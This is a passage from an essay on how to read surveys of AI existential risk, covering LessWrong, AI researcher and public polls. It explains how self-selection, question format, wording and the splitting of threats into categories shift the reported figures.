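| Disaster | 2011 (1,090 replies) | 2012 (1,195 replies) |
|---|---|---|
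| Engineered pandemic | 17.8% (1st) | 23.0% (1st) |
| Unfriendly AI | 16.5% (2nd) | 13.5% (3rd) |
| Nuclear war | 13.9% (3rd) | 13.1% (4th) |
| Environmental collapse | 13.3% (4th) | 14.5% (2nd) |
| Economic or political collapse | 12.3% (5th) | 11.6% (5th) |
| Natural pandemic | 8.2% (6th) | 8.4% (6th) |
| Nanotechnology | 4.2% (joint 7th) | 4.1% (7th) |
| Asteroid | 4.2% (joint 7th) | 3.6% (8th) |

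The published results for 2011 give 12.3% for environmental collapse, but 145 votes out of 1,090 is 13.3%.

AI's ranking is surprising because Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the site, is one of the best-known people warning that AI could kill everyone. If members just repeated his views, AI should have come first by a wide margin. A reader of the 2011 results asked whether the issue was too hard for most people to grasp, whether its advocates had explained it badly, or whether the result reflected the wisdom of crowds. Another reader replied that people would probably have seen a large majority for AI as evidence of groupthink.

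A simpler possible explanation is the 2100 deadline. Respondents also estimated when the "singularity", a hypothetical runaway acceleration of technology that many associate with superhuman AI, would come. The median answer in 2011 was 2080. Someone who expected such AI late in the century or after it could consider it the greatest danger and still think a pandemic more likely to kill 90% of humanity before 2100.

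Small differences in rank mean little here. Environmental collapse overtook AI in 2012 by 171 votes to 160, a gap that could easily arise by chance even in a random sample. The rise of engineered pandemics from 194 votes to 272 is too large for chance alone, but it does not show that members changed their minds, because only 39% of the 2012 respondents said they had taken an earlier survey.

The same problem affects the longer record. The median estimate of the chance that humanity will reach 2100 without such a catastrophe was 80% in 2011 and 2012 but 65% in 2023, when the number of replies had fallen to 558. Some people may have answered the 2023 question the wrong way round, because its heading referred to catastrophe and its text to avoiding one. In 2024, 279 people answered a corrected question, and their median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe was 30%, equivalent to a 70% chance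 of avoiding one. Members may have grown more worried since 2012, or calmer members may have stopped answering.

### Selection by topic

People who think a danger is negligible rarely spend their careers on it. Suppose that among 1,000 engineers, 900 put the chance of extinction from AI at 1% and 100 put it at 30%. If 1% of the unworried engineers and 40% of the worried ones go to work on AI safety, the field will consist of 9 people who say 1% and 40 who say 30%. Its median estimate will be 30%, although the median among all 1,000 engineers is 1%.

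This is selection by topic, which differs from nonresponse bias. If all 49 people in the example answered honestly, the response rate would be 100% and the median would still be 30%. Weighting cannot correct the result if the sample includes no unworried people. The lowest answer at the summit was 5%, so no weighting of those 59 answers could produce a median below 5%.

In the Harvard poll, 93% of respondents called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority before the talk. Kestin and Soares compare this with a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, in which about 40% agreed with the same sentence. Part of the gap may reflect the two years between the surveys, and only four of the 89 matched respondents at the talk were undergraduates. Still, a difference of more than 50 points on identical wording suggests that people who come to a talk about AI extinction are a poor guide to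 opinion even within the same university.

Müller and Bostrom found technical researchers much less worried than people at conferences on the philosophy of AI or on general intelligence. However, Kestin and Soares point out that career choice could also bias AI researchers towards low estimates. A student who expects AI to destroy humanity has a strong reason to avoid the field or to move into safety research. This selection may leave ordinary AI researchers too calm and safety researchers too worried.

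### Selection or knowledge

One objection to discounting safety researchers' views because of self-selection is that people who study a danger know most about it. Geologists also choose their field out of interest, but people do not dismiss their warnings about volcanoes for that reason. Safety researchers have read arguments that most programmers have never seen. Ignoring everyone who took a danger seriously enough to study it would leave only the opinions of people who had not studied it.

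This is a good reason not to discard the estimates, but it is no guide to how far to trust them. The comparison with geologists is imperfect. Geologists can check their methods against many past eruptions, and they can enter the field without believing that any particular volcano is about to erupt, whereas people often join AI safety because they believe the danger is large.

A single poll cannot show whether safety researchers give high estimates of risk because worried people choose the field or because people become worried as they learn more. A study could separate these explanations by asking students for an estimate before they choose a speciality and again some years later. If the future safety researchers were already far more worried than their classmates, selection would explain most of the gap. If they began at the same level and became more worried as they learned, knowledge would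 be a better explanation, although their new colleagues could also have influenced them. The study would also need to follow people who left the field, because specialists who stop believing the arguments and change jobs are missing from later polls of specialists.

An experiment would provide even stronger evidence. Researchers could pay randomly chosen engineers to spend several weeks studying the best arguments for and against existential risk from AI, then compare their estimates with those of engineers who had not done so. Choosing them at random would remove the effect of prior interest. Researchers could also test whether worried specialists make better short-term predictions about AI than unworried ones, although accurate predictions over two years do not guarantee good judgement about extinction.

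The existing polls give only weak evidence about whether knowing more about the subject changes people's estimates. At Harvard, people who already knew a lot about it were not significantly more or less worried before the talk than people who knew little. This suggests that prior study did not cause the audience's high estimates. But the audience had selected itself, which could hide a real relationship. If newcomers came only when they were already worried, while knowledgeable people came regardless of their views, the two groups could report similar levels of worry even if knowledge raised or lowered estimates in the wider population.

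Technical background made little difference to LessWrong respondents' answers. One member's analysis found that 14.4% of respondents who worked or studied in computing chose AI as the most likely disaster, against 13.5% of all respondents in 2012. Most of the computing group were programmers, not specialists in AI risk, so the result is weak evidence of what specialists know. It is some evidence against the idea that familiarity with computers is enough to make people fear AI, or to reassure them.

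### What an informal poll can establish

An informal poll can reveal disagreement inside a group that outsiders regard as united. The median answer at the summit was 25%, but answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and half the respondents fell between 14% and 50%. Nine respondents put the risk at 70% or more. That count holds however the organisers chose the guests, but estimating the share of all experts who hold this view requires a representative sample. In Bensinger's survey, one respondent gave about 2% for both questions and another gave more than 95% for both.

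Researchers also disagree about how a catastrophe would happen. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* covers an August 2020 poll sent to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, 75 of whom replied. Respondents estimated how likely each of several scenarios was if AI did cause an existential catastrophe, and they differed considerably over which was most likely. Selection by topic probably matters less for a question like this, because respondents assume the catastrophe happens and judge only its cause.

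A poll can also show that people who follow a field closely misjudge what its members think. In 2017, Bensinger estimated that at least 80% of AI safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of a drastic and permanent loss from unsolved safety problems above 10%. In his later survey, only 11 of the 19 safety and strategy researchers from those organisations (58%) gave more than 10% on the closest question. Someone who replied to *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, a post inviting guesses before the results came out, erred in the other direction, predicting a median of 6% for that question when the actual median was 20%. The survey's 44 replies are enough to reveal a large error, provided the people who did not reply are not too different.

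Changes of opinion are easier to measure than levels if the same people answer twice. At Harvard, 40 people answered only before the talk and 24 only afterwards. Kestin and Soares compared the answers of the 89 people who responded both times, because otherwise the departure of some sceptics could have looked like a change of mind. In this group, 29 people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it, and the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

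Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Nine of the fifteen people who had known only a little about the subject raised theirs, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that ten people are too few to show that experts react differently. They also note that people who had just heard a speaker warn of extinction may have felt pressure to give higher numbers, even in an anonymous poll. A comparison group that answered twice without hearing the talk would have shown how much estimates change without it. A third survey some weeks later would have shown whether the change lasted.

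## Free answers, fixed lists and ratings

In 2024 O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3.4% of those who answered named existential risk. They present this result as a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term dangers. Less than a year earlier, ESPAI's respondents had given a median probability of 5%, or 10% when the question was worded differently, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. The same group of researchers could produce both results, because 3.4% is the share who named existential risk as their main worry, while 5% is the median probability given for such an outcome.

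### What respondents do in each format

| Format | What respondents do | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | Write down the threats that come to mind | Which threats people think of unaided | Favours familiar threats and those in the news |
| Pick one | Choose one threat from a list | Which threat people put first | Ignores everything below first place |
| Pick several | Choose, for example, up to three | Which threats make people's shortlists | Percentages depend on how many each person picks |
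| Rating | Score each threat separately | How serious or likely each threat seems | People can give every threat the same score |
| Ranking | Put the whole list in order | Each person's complete order | Long lists tire people, and the order shows no distances |
| Best and worst | Choose the most and least serious threat in each of several small sets | How threats compare with one another | Shows nothing about the absolute level of danger |

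Asking respondents to pick only one threat can hide a danger that they all take seriously. Suppose 60 of 100 respondents consider nuclear war the greatest threat, 40 consider AI the greatest, and all 100 put pandemics second. Pandemics get no votes if each person picks one threat, but get 100 votes and come first if each picks two.

A full ranking would avoid this problem, but it is hard work. Saeri and colleagues listed 24 risks from AI, and anyone ranking all of them would have to settle the order of 276 pairs. Most people would probably know their top few and bottom few but order the rest without much thought.

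The best-and-worst method gets much of the same information from easier questions. If a respondent picks A as the most serious of four threats and D as the least, the researcher learns the order of five of the six pairs, all except B and C. After showing many such sets, the researcher can score each threat by how often people chose it as most serious, minus how often they chose it as least serious. However, a person who thinks every threat on the list is negligible can give the same answers as a person who expects any of them to kill everyone.

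Ratings show the level of concern, but people may rate threats they know nothing about. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes experiments in which Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked about proposed laws that hardly anyone could have heard of. About 30% of respondents gave an opinion, but 10% or fewer did when the researchers explicitly offered "no opinion" as an answer. A survey that asks for ratings of an obscure threat, such as molecular nanotechnology, should therefore include a "no opinion" option.

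The order of items on a list also affects answers, though usually not much. Kalton and Schuman report that respondents slightly favour the first item on a written list. When interviewers read the list aloud, some studies found an advantage for the last item and others found almost no effect. In one set of experiments the first item gained about 2%, which is enough to reverse the ranking of two nearly level threats but not to move one from the bottom of a list to the top. Organisers can easily deal with this by randomising the order for each respondent.

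Order can matter far more when people answer in steps. In an experiment on family income, interviewers asked one group whether they earned more than $5,000, then more than $7,500, and so on upwards until the person said no. In this group, 37.5% reported at least $15,000. With another group, interviewers started at $25,000 and went down until the person said yes, and 63.7% reported at least $15,000. People know their income much better than they know the chance of human extinction, so offering probabilities in rising or falling steps could probably shift survey answers at least as much.

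### Experiments on open and closed questions

An open question lets people answer in their own words, while a closed question supplies a list. Schuman and Presser compared the two in split-sample experiments in the 1970s, giving different versions of a question to comparable groups. In one of them they asked what people would most prefer in a job. Kalton and Schuman give these results:

| Answer | Chosen from a list | In people's own words |
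|---|---|---|
| Important work, feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| High income | 12.4% | almost the same |
| No danger of being fired | 7.2% | almost the same |
| Short hours, free time | 3.0% | somewhat lower |
| Satisfaction, liking the job | not offered | 17.0% |
| Pleasant or enjoyable work | not offered | 15.4% |
| Work conditions | not offered | 14.9% |

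Nearly 60% of the free answers fell outside the list's five options, yet 99% of the people given the list chose one of those five. Most people who would have said something else seem to have chosen the closest option. "Accomplishment", "satisfaction" and "enjoyable work" together made up 54% of the free answers, close to the 59% who chose "accomplishment" from the list, which did not include the other two.

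*Other Problems with Polls*, a chapter of a psychology textbook, reports an even larger gap from another Schuman and Presser experiment, which asked people what is most important for children to learn to prepare for life. When "to think for themselves" was on a list, 61.5% chose it, but only 4.6% of the people without a list gave that answer.

These results suggest that a list of threats can mislead in two ways. Few respondents will mention a threat that is missing from the list, even if they are free to add it, as happened with asteroids in the 2008 Oxford survey. Some respondents will also choose a broadly worded threat when they had something narrower or slightly different in mind.

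Basing a fixed list on earlier free answers helps only partly. Schuman and Presser repeated the job experiment with a list drawn from the first round's free answers. The new categories still covered only 58% of what people said in their own words, and the free-answer and fixed-list versions still gave different percentages for the items they shared.

It isn't obvious whether free answers or fixed lists come closer to what people think. Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, found in an experiment that free answers do, on balance, reflect people's important concerns. Schuman and Presser found indirect evidence that answers to a well-made list are sometimes more valid. They still thought that abandoning open questions "would be a serious mistake", in a passage that Rosenfeld Media, a publisher of books on design research, quotes on its website.

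Respondents may not have a settled opinion for either format to measure. Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue that most citizens have a mix of partly inconsistent ideas and no ready-made view as specific as a survey requires. On this account, a list or a particular phrase brings some of those ideas to mind but not others. AI researchers know their own field far better than the average citizen knows politics, but only about one in ten of ESPAI's respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Most of them may not have a settled view on extinction either.

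### How 3.4% and 5% can describe the same people

O'Donovan and colleagues received 3,718 answers to their free-text question and sorted them by hand into 51 categories, counting some answers in more than one. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). About 126 people (3.4%) worried most about existential risk, fewer than worried most about hype (5.1%). Another 1.4% said nothing about AI worried them.

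Now imagine 30 researchers who answer both this question and a question about the probability of extinction.

| Number of researchers | Main worry in their own words | Probability of extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Extinction | 30% |
| 6 | Criminals using AI | 10% |
| 10 | Misinformation | 5% |
| 7 | Job losses | 2% |
| 6 | Hype | 0% |

One of the 30 researchers (3.3%) names extinction as their main worry. The researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone is 5%. Seventeen of them put the chance at 5% or higher, and 16 of those 17 name something else as their main worry.

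The ten who name misinformation are not being inconsistent, since they may see it as a harm that is already happening and extinction as a much less likely one that someone will probably prevent. ESPAI respondents also expressed the most concern about the spread of false information.

The same percentage of free-text answers naming extinction is compatible with almost any median probability of extinction. If the ten people who wrote "misinformation" had written "extinction" but kept their 5% estimates, the share naming extinction would have risen from 3% to 37% and the median would not have changed. If everyone except the first researcher had considered extinction impossible, the share would still be 3% and the median would be zero.

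Karanam therefore goes too far in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* by answering that the London survey "suggests not". Karanam did most of the sorting and read thousands of the answers. Those answers show that very few researchers consider extinction their greatest worry about AI, but they don't show how many are worried about it at all.

O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude that researchers tend to regard AI as a "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence. Another question in their survey makes this doubtful, because 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and 24% disagreed. The survey did not define the term, so some of the 51% may have had something modest in mind, but people's main worries about AI are clearly a poor guide to what they think it could become.

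The London team also gave the same respondents a list of possible negative effects on people's lives and let them tick as many as they liked. They most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime. In the free answers, only 4.0% mentioned privacy, 1.1% the sources of training data, 1.2% security and 0.9% fraud, though some of those who wrote about malicious use probably had cybercrime in mind. Researchers evidently recognise many harms they would not name as their greatest worry. Disinformation was common in both formats, which makes its high position on the list more convincing than that of the other two.

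### What else separates the London survey from ESPAI

The surveys differ in more than format. The London team invited a wider range of researchers than AI Impacts, offered no payment and asked its questions about eight months later. Of the 4,260 people in the London dataset, 542 left the free-text question blank.

The difference in sample is unlikely to explain much. Among respondents who thought artificial general intelligence inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or about keeping AI under control, compared with 1% of those who did not think so. Even a sample made up entirely of people who thought it inevitable would therefore have produced a low number in free text.

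The wording of the question could matter much more. In *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (2011), Yeager, Larson and colleagues showed how much wording can change the answers to an open question. In 2009 they randomly assigned each of 906 American adults one of four versions of a standard polling question about the most important problem.

| Question | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or the environment |
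|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country today | 49% | 1% |
| Most important problem facing the world today | 32% | 7% |
| Most important problem facing the world in the future | 21% | 14% |
| Most serious future problem for the world if nothing is done to stop it | 10% | 25% |

Global warming and the environment went from being rarely mentioned to being the most common answer. In a telephone survey of 1,005 people, the share giving this answer similarly rose from 2% to 21% between the first and last versions of the question. Yeager and colleagues had added the words "if nothing is done to stop it" because they suspected that people leave out a serious problem when they expect society to solve it.

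The London question resembles the first version in the table more than the last. It was about people's current worries and didn't mention the future or what might happen if nobody acts. If O'Donovan and colleagues had asked for the most serious problem AI will cause in the future if nothing is done to stop it, the share naming existential risk would probably have been higher than 3.4%. It is unclear how much higher, since Yeager and colleagues studied the American public and a different danger.

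AI Impacts could settle much of this by adding the London question to the next ESPAI. Asking it of a random half of the sample, before any questions about extinction, would show how many ESPAI respondents name existential risk unprompted. Then asking the same people for the probability of extinction would show how likely it seems to those who named other worries.

### Public polls on the causes of extinction

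Pollsters have used several question formats to ask the general public what might cause human extinction. In the summer of 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause extinction in the next 100 years. A year earlier, the polling company YouGov (2023) had asked Britons to choose up to three causes from a list.

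The percentages are not directly comparable because, as Rethink Priorities points out, nearly everyone who wrote their own answers gave three, while YouGov's respondents seem to have chosen about two each. The table therefore also gives each threat's rough share of all answers, calculated by dividing the free-text percentages by three and the list percentages by two.

| Threat | Free text, 2024 | List, 2023 | Share of free answers | Share of list choices |
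|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% | 19% | 19% |
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 42% | 55% | 14% | 28% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% | 12% | 15% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% | 8% | 10% |
| AI | 9% | 17% | 3% | 9% |

After this correction, climate change has the same share in both formats, and pandemics and asteroids have slightly larger shares on the list. AI's share nearly triples. Nuclear war's share also rises a lot, but at least partly because many people who wrote their own answers put only "war", which Rethink Priorities counted separately. That explanation doesn't apply to AI, so being on the list probably did raise its share.

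Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until they see it listed as an option, or that they think of it but fear looking silly if they write it down. The polls cannot distinguish between these explanations. They also took place in different years, and YouGov's followed many headlines about AI causing extinction, so the timing may explain some of the gap.

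A limit of three answers can also distort comparisons between groups. Supporters of Reform, a right-wing party, were the most likely to name AI, although the party's manifesto did not mention it. Rethink Priorities thinks this may be because Reform voters were much less likely to name climate change, which left more of them with an answer to spare. If so, they are no more worried about AI than anyone else.

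Rethink Priorities asked the British public about extinction, and 9% mentioned AI. In the London survey, O'Donovan and colleagues asked about AI, and 3.4% mentioned extinction. Because the questions differed, these figures do not show that the public worries more than the experts.

Three organisations asked people in the United States about AI and extinction in April 2023, so their surveys differ little in timing. One was the Existential Risk Observatory, which tracks public awareness of such risks.

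| Organisation | Task | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory | Write down the three likeliest causes of extinction within 100 years | 12% named it |
| Rethink Priorities | Pick the single likeliest cause from a list | 4% chose it |
| Rethink Priorities | Rate the likelihood of extinction from AI within 50 years | 22% said at least "moderately likely" |
| YouGov | Rate the likelihood of each of nine causes | 44% said "somewhat" or "very" likely |
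| YouGov | Rate concern about each of nine causes | 46% were somewhat or very concerned |

A newspaper could accurately report that 4% of Americans see AI as the main threat to human survival, or that 44% think it likely to wipe out humanity. The 4% and the 22% come from the same Rethink Priorities poll of 2,444 people, the first from a list question and the second from a rating question. On the list, 42% picked nuclear war as the likeliest cause of extinction, and AI came last of the five specific threats. But someone who picks nuclear war can still think extinction from AI moderately likely. Format may not explain the whole difference, because only the rating question had a time limit.

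The 22% and 44% figures both come from ratings, so fixed lists don't explain the gap between them. YouGov set no time limit, and the labels on the two scales also differed. Rethink Priorities offered the answer "only slightly likely", which someone who sees a small but real chance of extinction could choose. The same person might have answered "somewhat likely" on YouGov's scale.

YouGov's respondents ranked the nine causes differently by likelihood and by concern. An act of God came third for likelihood, with 62%, but sixth for concern, with 42%. AI came seventh for likelihood and fifth for concern. Perhaps many believers expect God to end the world but see no reason to be concerned about it. The same 1,000 people gave both sets of ratings, so a difference in sample cannot explain the change in ranking.

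The poll also contains evidence that naming a threat makes people more concerned. YouGov first asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, without mentioning a cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When YouGov then named nuclear weapons as a possible cause, 66% were. Logically, the second figure should not be higher, because anyone concerned that nuclear weapons will end the human race has reason to be concerned that it will end. One respondent in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes, including an alien invasion. Ratings allow this, whereas a list with a limited number of choices would have forced those people to set priorities.

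Changing a survey does not always change the answers. Earlier that month, YouGov had asked 20,810 adults the same question about AI, just after a question that quoted technology leaders' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics suspected that the quotation had alarmed people. In the second poll, YouGov moved the question containing the quotation to later in the survey and asked about eight other threats alongside AI. In both polls, 46% were at least somewhat concerned about AI.

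### Which differences come from the format

Schuman and Presser, and later Yeager and colleagues, gave comparable groups different versions of a question at the same time. Their experiments are the strongest evidence that the question itself changes answers, but the questions were about jobs, children and national problems, not extinction. YouGov's ratings of likelihood and concern came from the same respondents, as did Rethink Priorities' 4% and 22% and the London survey's list and free answers. Differences in sample or date therefore can't explain those gaps, although the questions differed in more than format. The contrasts between free text and lists in the British and American polls, and between 3.4% and 5% among AI researchers, come from separate surveys. None of these pollsters randomly gave some people a list of threats and others a blank space.

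In a 1987 article that the polling blog Mystery Pollster quotes, Schuman and Jacqueline Scott concluded from such experiments that researchers should give up hope of measuring even the "absolute ranking of preferences". They recommended studying changes over time and differences between groups instead, on the assumption that a question's quirks affect answers in the same way in every year and group.

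Question format can affect comparisons between groups. In the job experiment, men were more likely than women to choose pay and advancement from the list, but Schuman and Presser found no such difference in the free answers. A comparison of university and industry researchers, for example, could likewise depend on whether the survey gave them a list of threats.

Changes over time are more reliable if the pollster keeps the question the same. In YouGov's British list question, the share choosing AI rose from 5% in 2016 to 17% in 2023. The Existential Risk Observatory has put its free-text question to about 300 Americans at a time since December 2022. The share naming AI rose from 7% in that first survey to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. Otto reports the December 2025 figure in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. Rethink Priorities reports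 that 11% named AI in a Dutch version.

With samples of 300, the rise from 12% to 15% could easily be chance, but the rise from 24% to 34% probably isn't. The Observatory warns that some participants don't take the questions seriously and that the 34% means little on its own. The upward trend is more believable than any single figure. The Observatory sensibly treats the percentage as a measure of awareness, since free-text answers record what comes to mind. The rise could mean that more Americans now believe AI might end humanity, or that many have merely heard other people say so.

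## How dividing threats into categories changes their order

Anyone who lists threats has to decide how finely to divide them. AI can be one item beside nuclear war and pandemics, or several, such as misuse by terrorists, loss of control, and war between countries competing over AI. Saeri and colleagues divided AI into 24 risks. The 2012 LessWrong poll listed engineered and natural pandemics separately, and together they received 31.4% of the votes, more than twice the share of any other threat.

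Adding votes in this way assumes that people would have given the same answers if the organiser had listed pandemics only once. But psychologists' experiments suggest that dividing an item changes the numbers people give for that item and for everything else on the list.

### Why the parts seem likelier than the whole

In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler argue that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "Death due to an accident" covers the same cases as "death due to a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident", but people usually judge the longer description more probable.

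According to the theory, a person weighs the evidence that comes to mind for a description A against the evidence for its alternative B. If s(A) and s(B) stand for the strength of that evidence, called support, the judged probability of A is

P(A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Dividing A into parts A₁ and A₂ can raise its support but not lower it:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Suppose a catastrophe has happened and a respondent estimates the probability that AI caused it. If AI has a support of 1 and all other causes together have 9, the answer is 1/10, or 10%. If the survey lists three kinds of AI disaster and this raises AI's support to 1.5, the answer rises to 1.5/10.5, or 14%. If the survey instead divides up the other causes and this raises their support to 12, the answer falls to 1/13, or 8%.

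In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested the theory on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Each doctor read a short description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them, chosen at random, divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list, which named three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. "None of the above" received 50% on the short list. The same cases received 69% on the long list, where they were split between the three added diagnoses and "none of the above".

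With the longer list, the doctors also gave gastroenteritis a probability of 16% instead of 31%. If their answers added up to 100%, as the instructions required, ectopic pregnancy received about 19% on the short list and 15% on the long one. Gastroenteritis was therefore about 12 points ahead of ectopic pregnancy on the short list and about one point ahead on the long one. A ranking of threats could change just as much because of items unrelated to the two threats a reader wants to compare.

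The effect also appears when people judge one item at a time. Redelmeier and colleagues described a 67-year-old heart attack patient to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each for the probability of one of four outcomes. The average answers were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for dying after discharge but within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. Exactly one of these must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but the averages add up to 164%.

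The excess apparently arises when a question names one possibility and leaves several others unnamed. To check whether people simply overestimate whatever they are asked about, Redelmeier and colleagues asked some medical students for the probability that the same patient would survive the hospital stay and others for the probability that he would die. The averages were 78% and 21%, a total of 99%, whereas general overestimation would have pushed the total above 100%.

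Naming possibilities can also affect recommendations. Another group of students read about a woman with a fever and a headache. When sinusitis was the only possible cause listed, 20% recommended a brain scan. When four more serious conditions were also listed, 32% did. A survey that lists many kinds of AI disaster might similarly increase support for measures against AI, even among people who already knew about all of them.

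People's probability estimates can add up to more than 100% even when they answer in words instead of percentages. In *Medicine in words and numbers*, participants judged how likely several possible diagnoses were on verbal, numerical or combined scales. Their totals exceeded 100% on all three scales, and by more when the list of diagnoses was longer.

### The pull towards equal shares

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, describe a related effect called partition dependence. People start by giving every item on a list the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but it also affected top experts in decision analysis, the field that studies how to make such estimates. Fox and Clemen argue that the bias cannot be fully explained by the list reminding people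 of possibilities they had forgotten.

*Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated several experiments on this effect with 603 Americans. One experiment asked for the probability that the warmest day of the following week would fall on a weekday. One wording led people to think of two outcomes, weekday or weekend, and splitting the probability equally between them gives 50%. The other led them to think of seven days, and an equal split gives the five weekdays a total of 71%. The average answers were 57% with the first wording and 67% with the second.

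A simple model describes this behaviour. If a list has n items, and q is the share a person would give an item after careful thought, then

stated share = k/n + (1 − k)q

Here k is the strength of the pull towards equal shares, from 0 (no pull) to 1 (the person considers only the number of items). *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (Clemen and Ulu, 2008) proposes a model of this general form.

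Ding and Feldman's results allow a rough estimate of k. They randomly assigned people to the two wordings, so the average q should be about the same in both groups. The gap between the groups' average answers should then equal k times the gap between the two equal shares.

| Event | Equal share, first wording | Equal share, second wording | Average answers | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmest day is a weekday | 50% | 71% | 57%, 67% | 0.47 |
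| A described applicant gets a job | 50% | 10% | 60%, 48% | 0.31 |
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50% | 14% | 32%, 27% | 0.15 |
| Michigan wins a lacrosse title | 50% | 14% | 28%, 25% | 0.08 |
| IBM shares rise more than 29 others | 50% | 3% | 20%, 18% | 0.04 |

The difference for IBM could easily be chance, and the one for lacrosse was statistically significant in only one of two tests. In the original version of the job experiment, the median answers were 40% and 23%, which implies a k of about 0.43. Ding and Feldman mostly found weaker effects than the original experiments did, and no effect when people chose between a safe payment and a bet on IBM. The bias towards equal shares seems to be real, but its strength varies too much for anyone to apply a standard correction to a survey.

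### How splitting AI can raise it and lower it

Suppose that, after careful thought, respondents would give AI a 10% share of the risk, so that q = 0.10, and that k = 0.4. As one of four items, AI receives

0.4/4 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.16

Now the organiser splits AI into three items and leaves the other threats alone, so AI has three places on a list of six. Its total becomes

3 × 0.4/6 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.26

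The table adds invented figures for the three other threats.

| Threat | Share after careful thought | Stated share, AI as one of four items | Stated share, AI as three of six items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Pandemics | 30% | 28% | 25% |
| Climate change | 20% | 22% | 19% |
| AI, all items together | 10% | 16% | 26% |

Adding up the shares for the three kinds of AI disaster moves AI from last place to second, although nobody has learned anything new about it. If the organiser publishes the six items separately, each kind of AI disaster has about 9% and AI takes the bottom three places. A campaigner could therefore split AI in the questionnaire, then add up the shares in the press release to make it look more dangerous, or report them separately to make it look less so.

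The pull narrows the gaps between items within a single list but keeps their order, because each item receives the same k/n. The order changes when someone adds items together or compares lists that divide the threats differently.

A k of 0.4 is probably too high for experts asked about extinction. If a question asks only whether AI will cause extinction, there are two outcomes and the equal share is 50%. Someone who answers 5% cannot have a k above 0.1, because k/2 would then exceed 5%. In ESPAI, where the medians were 5% or 10%, k is at most 0.1 or 0.2 under the model for at least half the respondents. With k = 0.1, splitting AI in the example raises its share only from 11.5% to 14%, and AI stays in last place. It overtakes climate change only if k is above about 0.23.

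Even a moderate pull toward equal shares could matter when the considered probability is low. Müller and Bostrom's respondents divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, and the most cited authors among them gave existential catastrophe 8% on average. If k was 0.2, the pull contributed 4 of those 8 points, and their considered probability was 5%. Splitting existential catastrophe into extinction and permanent loss without extinction would then have raised the combined figure to about 11%.

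The best way for an organiser to guard against this effect would be to give a random half of the respondents one item for AI and the other half three, then report both results. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at a similar level of detail. This is sensible for threats as well, but it is hard to do because "nuclear war" refers to a weapon and a use for it, while "AI" refers to a whole technology. There is no agreed way to decide how many kinds of AI disaster should be listed alongside nuclear war.

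### Sorting free answers

Free-text questions give respondents no list, so the number of items cannot influence their answers. The researchers who sort the answers must still choose categories, and their choice affects the ranking because dividing a category spreads its answers across smaller ones. For the London survey, O'Donovan and colleagues began with 65 codes grouped under 35 broader headings and ended with 51 codes. "Existential risk" came 16th, with 3.4%.

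Four other codes cover related worries: "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). Together with existential risk, they add up to 12.0%, more than the 10.6% for malicious use, the most common single code. A newspaper could therefore have reported that AI researchers worry most about advanced AI escaping human control.

That headline would be unreliable for two reasons. The first is that 12.0% is the highest possible figure for the merged category, because an answer could have up to three codes and some answers may have been counted twice. The percentages for all the codes add up to about 137%, so the average answer had roughly 1.4 codes. For example, O'Donovan and colleagues quote the answer "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction", which could reasonably count under both existential risk and control. If double counting accounts for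 more than 1.4 percentage points of the 12.0%, the merged category falls below malicious use.

Two published results suggest how much double counting there is, but they conflict. The four codes about how people use AI add up to 26.8%, while O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers had at least one of them. Double counting at the same rate would reduce the merged category from 12.0% to about 11.2%, which would still put it just ahead. But only 5% of respondents who thought artificial general intelligence inevitable worried about "existential risk/alignment", and the share was lower among those who did not think it inevitable. If that figure covers both codes together, they overlap heavily, and the merged category probably has less than 10%. Settling this would require recounting the answers.

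The second reason is that anyone who merges one group of codes should merge the others too.

| Merged category | Codes included | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful or incorrect use | Malicious use, misuse | 20.5% |
| Wealth and corporate power | Power concentration, inequality, profit-driven, tech companies | 13.0% |
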